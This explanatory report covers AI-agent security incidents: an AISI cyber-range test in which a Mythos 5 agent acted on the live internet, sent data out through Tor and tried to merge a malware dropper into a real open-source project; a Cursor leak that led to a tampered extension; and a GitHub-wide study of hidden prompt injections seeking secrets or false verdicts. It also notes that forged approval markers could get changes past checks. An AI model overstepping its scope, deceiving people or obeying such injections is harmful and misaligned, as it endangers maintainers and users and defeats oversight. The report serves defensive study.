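More recently, an AI agent that nobody had hijacked tried to plant code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the attempt, which happened during a routine test. The institute (AISI) measures what the most capable models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

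AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 of the runs, accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code merged into a real open-source project while still working on its task. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a target inside the cyber range.

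The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then examined all 122 runs through automated scans of the transcripts and expert review.

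The monitor detected unusual traffic, not malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a pull request sent to GitHub over an ordinary connection might not have set off an alert. AISI says this was general monitoring that worked after the fact, and that a system built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The people who looked at the pull request recognised the code as malicious. According to SC Media, Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the pull request contained a dropper, a program that installs other malware. Demir met resistance in the discussion and began to doubt this, but confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment and evaluating it with Claude's help. The maintainer agreed and closed the pull request. Demir also found a prompt injection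 aimed at the maintainer's own coding agent, in an issue on another of the maintainer's projects.

Running the code helped because a dropper does something an ordinary contribution has no reason to do. Running the invoice function would have helped much less, because it delivers invoices with or without the ownership check.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. But it says several attempts came close to succeeding, and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them. Vigilance is a weak safeguard, since most agents' pull requests in the projects Duma and colleagues studied had no human reviewer on record.

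The test conditions make it hard to say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere:

- AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse as well as allowing internet access. The models were not commercially available in this configuration.
- In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. However, agents sometimes misbehaved even with the correct instructions.
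- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the open internet in this way.
- AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

The agent was also trying to solve a security challenge, not fix a bug, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how often a hijacked coding agent would plant code. The maintainer was in a much more typical position, having to decide whether a stranger's proposed change was safe.

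### A leak that led to a tampered extension

A leak and an attack on software can also be two stages of one incident. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent and runs a marketplace for extensions. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that on 29 October 2026 the marketplace offered an unofficial, maliciously modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. The copy was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and reached at most 5,000 users. The hijacked package releases that Santos-Grueiro studied were available for a median of about three hours.

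The extension tried to install a lasting backdoor on the user's computer and sent details about the machine to the attacker's server. The attacker couldn't have logged in to most of the affected machines because of errors in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights. Cursor removed the extension as soon as it was detected, but the notice doesn't include how Cursor detected it.

Once Cursor knew about the extension, the affected machines were easy to find because the extension left a particular login key in a known file. Cursor published a short command that searches for the key, and worked with the attacker's hosting provider to shut down the server.

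Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traced the attack to a leak of coding-agent records. Cursor had shared them with Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for it. An attacker obtained the access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied some of the records. The copied records were transcripts of agents' work, which Cursor had permission to use for training, and a few contained credentials that nobody had removed. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed this way.

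The attacker used those few to get into several online tools that Cursor's staff relied on, and took archived source code, customer support data and more credentials. One of the stolen credentials then gave the attacker a way to publish the tampered extension. Cursor says the attacker never reached the separate system it uses to ship its editor.

Cursor says its monitoring systems identified the intrusion. It doesn't say when the first theft happened, so it is unclear how long the attacker went unnoticed. The exposed credentials had probably been in the records for much longer, since most of the records dated from 2025. Afterwards, Cursor added secret scanning to all its code repositories and extended it to other internal data. A scanner might have found at least some of the credentials before the attacker did, because scanners are built to recognise that kind of secret.

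In this leak, the agents recorded credentials during ordinary work and a person later stole the records, so no agent had to be hijacked. A check on the agents' outgoing connections would have missed the theft because the data left from a storage system that a partner was allowed to read.

Researchers have also made hijacked agents leak data directly. Nakibly and Babo cite demonstrations in which text in pull request titles and issue comments made Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot agents running in GitHub's automation service reveal credentials. In another demonstration, a public issue caused an agent connected to GitHub to reveal the contents of private repositories. The researchers knew immediately that these attacks had worked because they carried them out themselves, so the demonstrations don't show how soon a real victim would have noticed.

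### What hidden text on GitHub asks agents to do

Nakibly and Babo searched a large part of GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI agents, whereas most case reports begin when somebody notices a problem. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. They also collected about 48 million issues, pull requests, comments and reviews from a less complete archive that reached back to August 2025.

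About 4.9 million of these items had text that GitHub hides from readers, most of it unrelated to AI. Two AI models narrowed them down to 13,141. The researchers discarded 7,890 whose hidden text came entirely from the projects' own templates, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand. They found 2,281 items with hidden text for AI agents, or about 16 per million items in the full set.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Who mostly writes it | Example |
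|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | The project's owners and members | One agent claims an issue so that others skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | Contributors and project members | A request to review the code in Japanese |
| Restricting agents | 345 | Projects, often through templates | An order to leave a section for humans alone |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | Mostly outsiders | A request for the agent's secrets |

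Hidden text for agents is therefore usually harmless. Its rate more than doubled between June and September, mainly because more projects were using it to coordinate their own agents. The number of attacks showed no clear trend.

More than half of the attacks (24 of 43) were aimed at an agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts new issues. Nineteen targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The attackers seldom used throwaway accounts. Their accounts had a median age of 2.8 years, counting only those that still existed. Some attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works.

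Attacks were hard to tell from harmless instructions even after the hidden text had been isolated. Of the 5,251 items people reviewed, the AI model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of those were. The other 11 attacks were among items the model had classified as merely steering what an agent writes.

Attacks also tend to stay online. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still there with their hidden text intact, including one from December 2025. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, so they may have noticed a problem, but an agent can still read a closed issue.

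To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five current models in a simulation. Four of the models never did what the attacker wanted. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied at least partly with eight attacks. These were four of the 19 that sought secrets and four of the eight that tried to make an agent give a false verdict. Small, fast models are a natural choice for sorting every new issue, so projects may be using the most vulnerable of the five for this job.

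None of the five carried out the one request for a backdoor, which was to make a game bot secretly award points. But the simulation recorded only each model's first response, and a coding agent would normally read some of the project's code before changing it. One response is therefore rarely enough to show whether an agent would eventually write a backdoor, though it is often enough to show an agent sending out a secret.

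In 10 projects, the study also found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check. If the software that reads a marker doesn't verify who wrote it, an outsider could forge one and get a harmful change past a check without hiding anything in the code. Nakibly and Babo didn't test whether that would work, and they found no attack that had tried it.

### The cases nobody has found

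Case reports include only the leaks and backdoors that somebody discovered. If backdoors are harder to discover, the reports will undercount backdoors more than leaks, and we can't tell from the reports how much more.

Suppose attackers succeed with 100 leaks and 100 backdoors in a year, and victims discover 80 of the leaks but only 10 of the backdoors. Anyone counting reports would conclude that leaks were eight times as common. But the reports would be the same if there had been 100 leaks and only 12 backdoors, and victims had discovered 10 of the 12. Collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these two situations.

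The times to discovery have a similar bias. The tampered vsFTPd release lasted several days and the Cursor extension 11 hours, but a backdoor planted in 2011 and still undiscovered isn't in any average. If any old backdoors remain hidden, the true average must be longer than the recorded one.

Even after a backdoor is found, it may not be counted as an attack. If a developer notices that the ownership check is missing from the invoice function, the company will probably fix it and record an ordinary vulnerability. To count it as an attack, someone would have to trace it to the stranger's issue and find the injected instruction there. A stolen token found on an attacker's server is much less likely to be mistaken for a programming error.

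This may help explain why none of the planted code in these cases resembles the invoice backdoor. The planted code opened a way into a machine, ran an outsider's commands or installed malware. Attackers may prefer such payloads because they are useful against many victims at once. Or they may also plant subtle flaws that victims either never find or mistake for careless errors. The cases fit both explanations.

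Some leaks also go undiscovered, particularly when data goes to a destination the company permits. A thief who only reads a stolen document may never give the victim a reason to investigate. So the records undercount both leaks and backdoors, and the claim that they undercount backdoors more is based on the detection experiments, not on the cases.

A more complete count requires someone to search a whole set of records instead of waiting for an alarm. Nakibly and Babo did this for hidden requests, although they couldn't see which requests had succeeded. AISI could go further because it had transcripts of all 122 runs. It started from a single alert about network traffic and found 19 actions. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.
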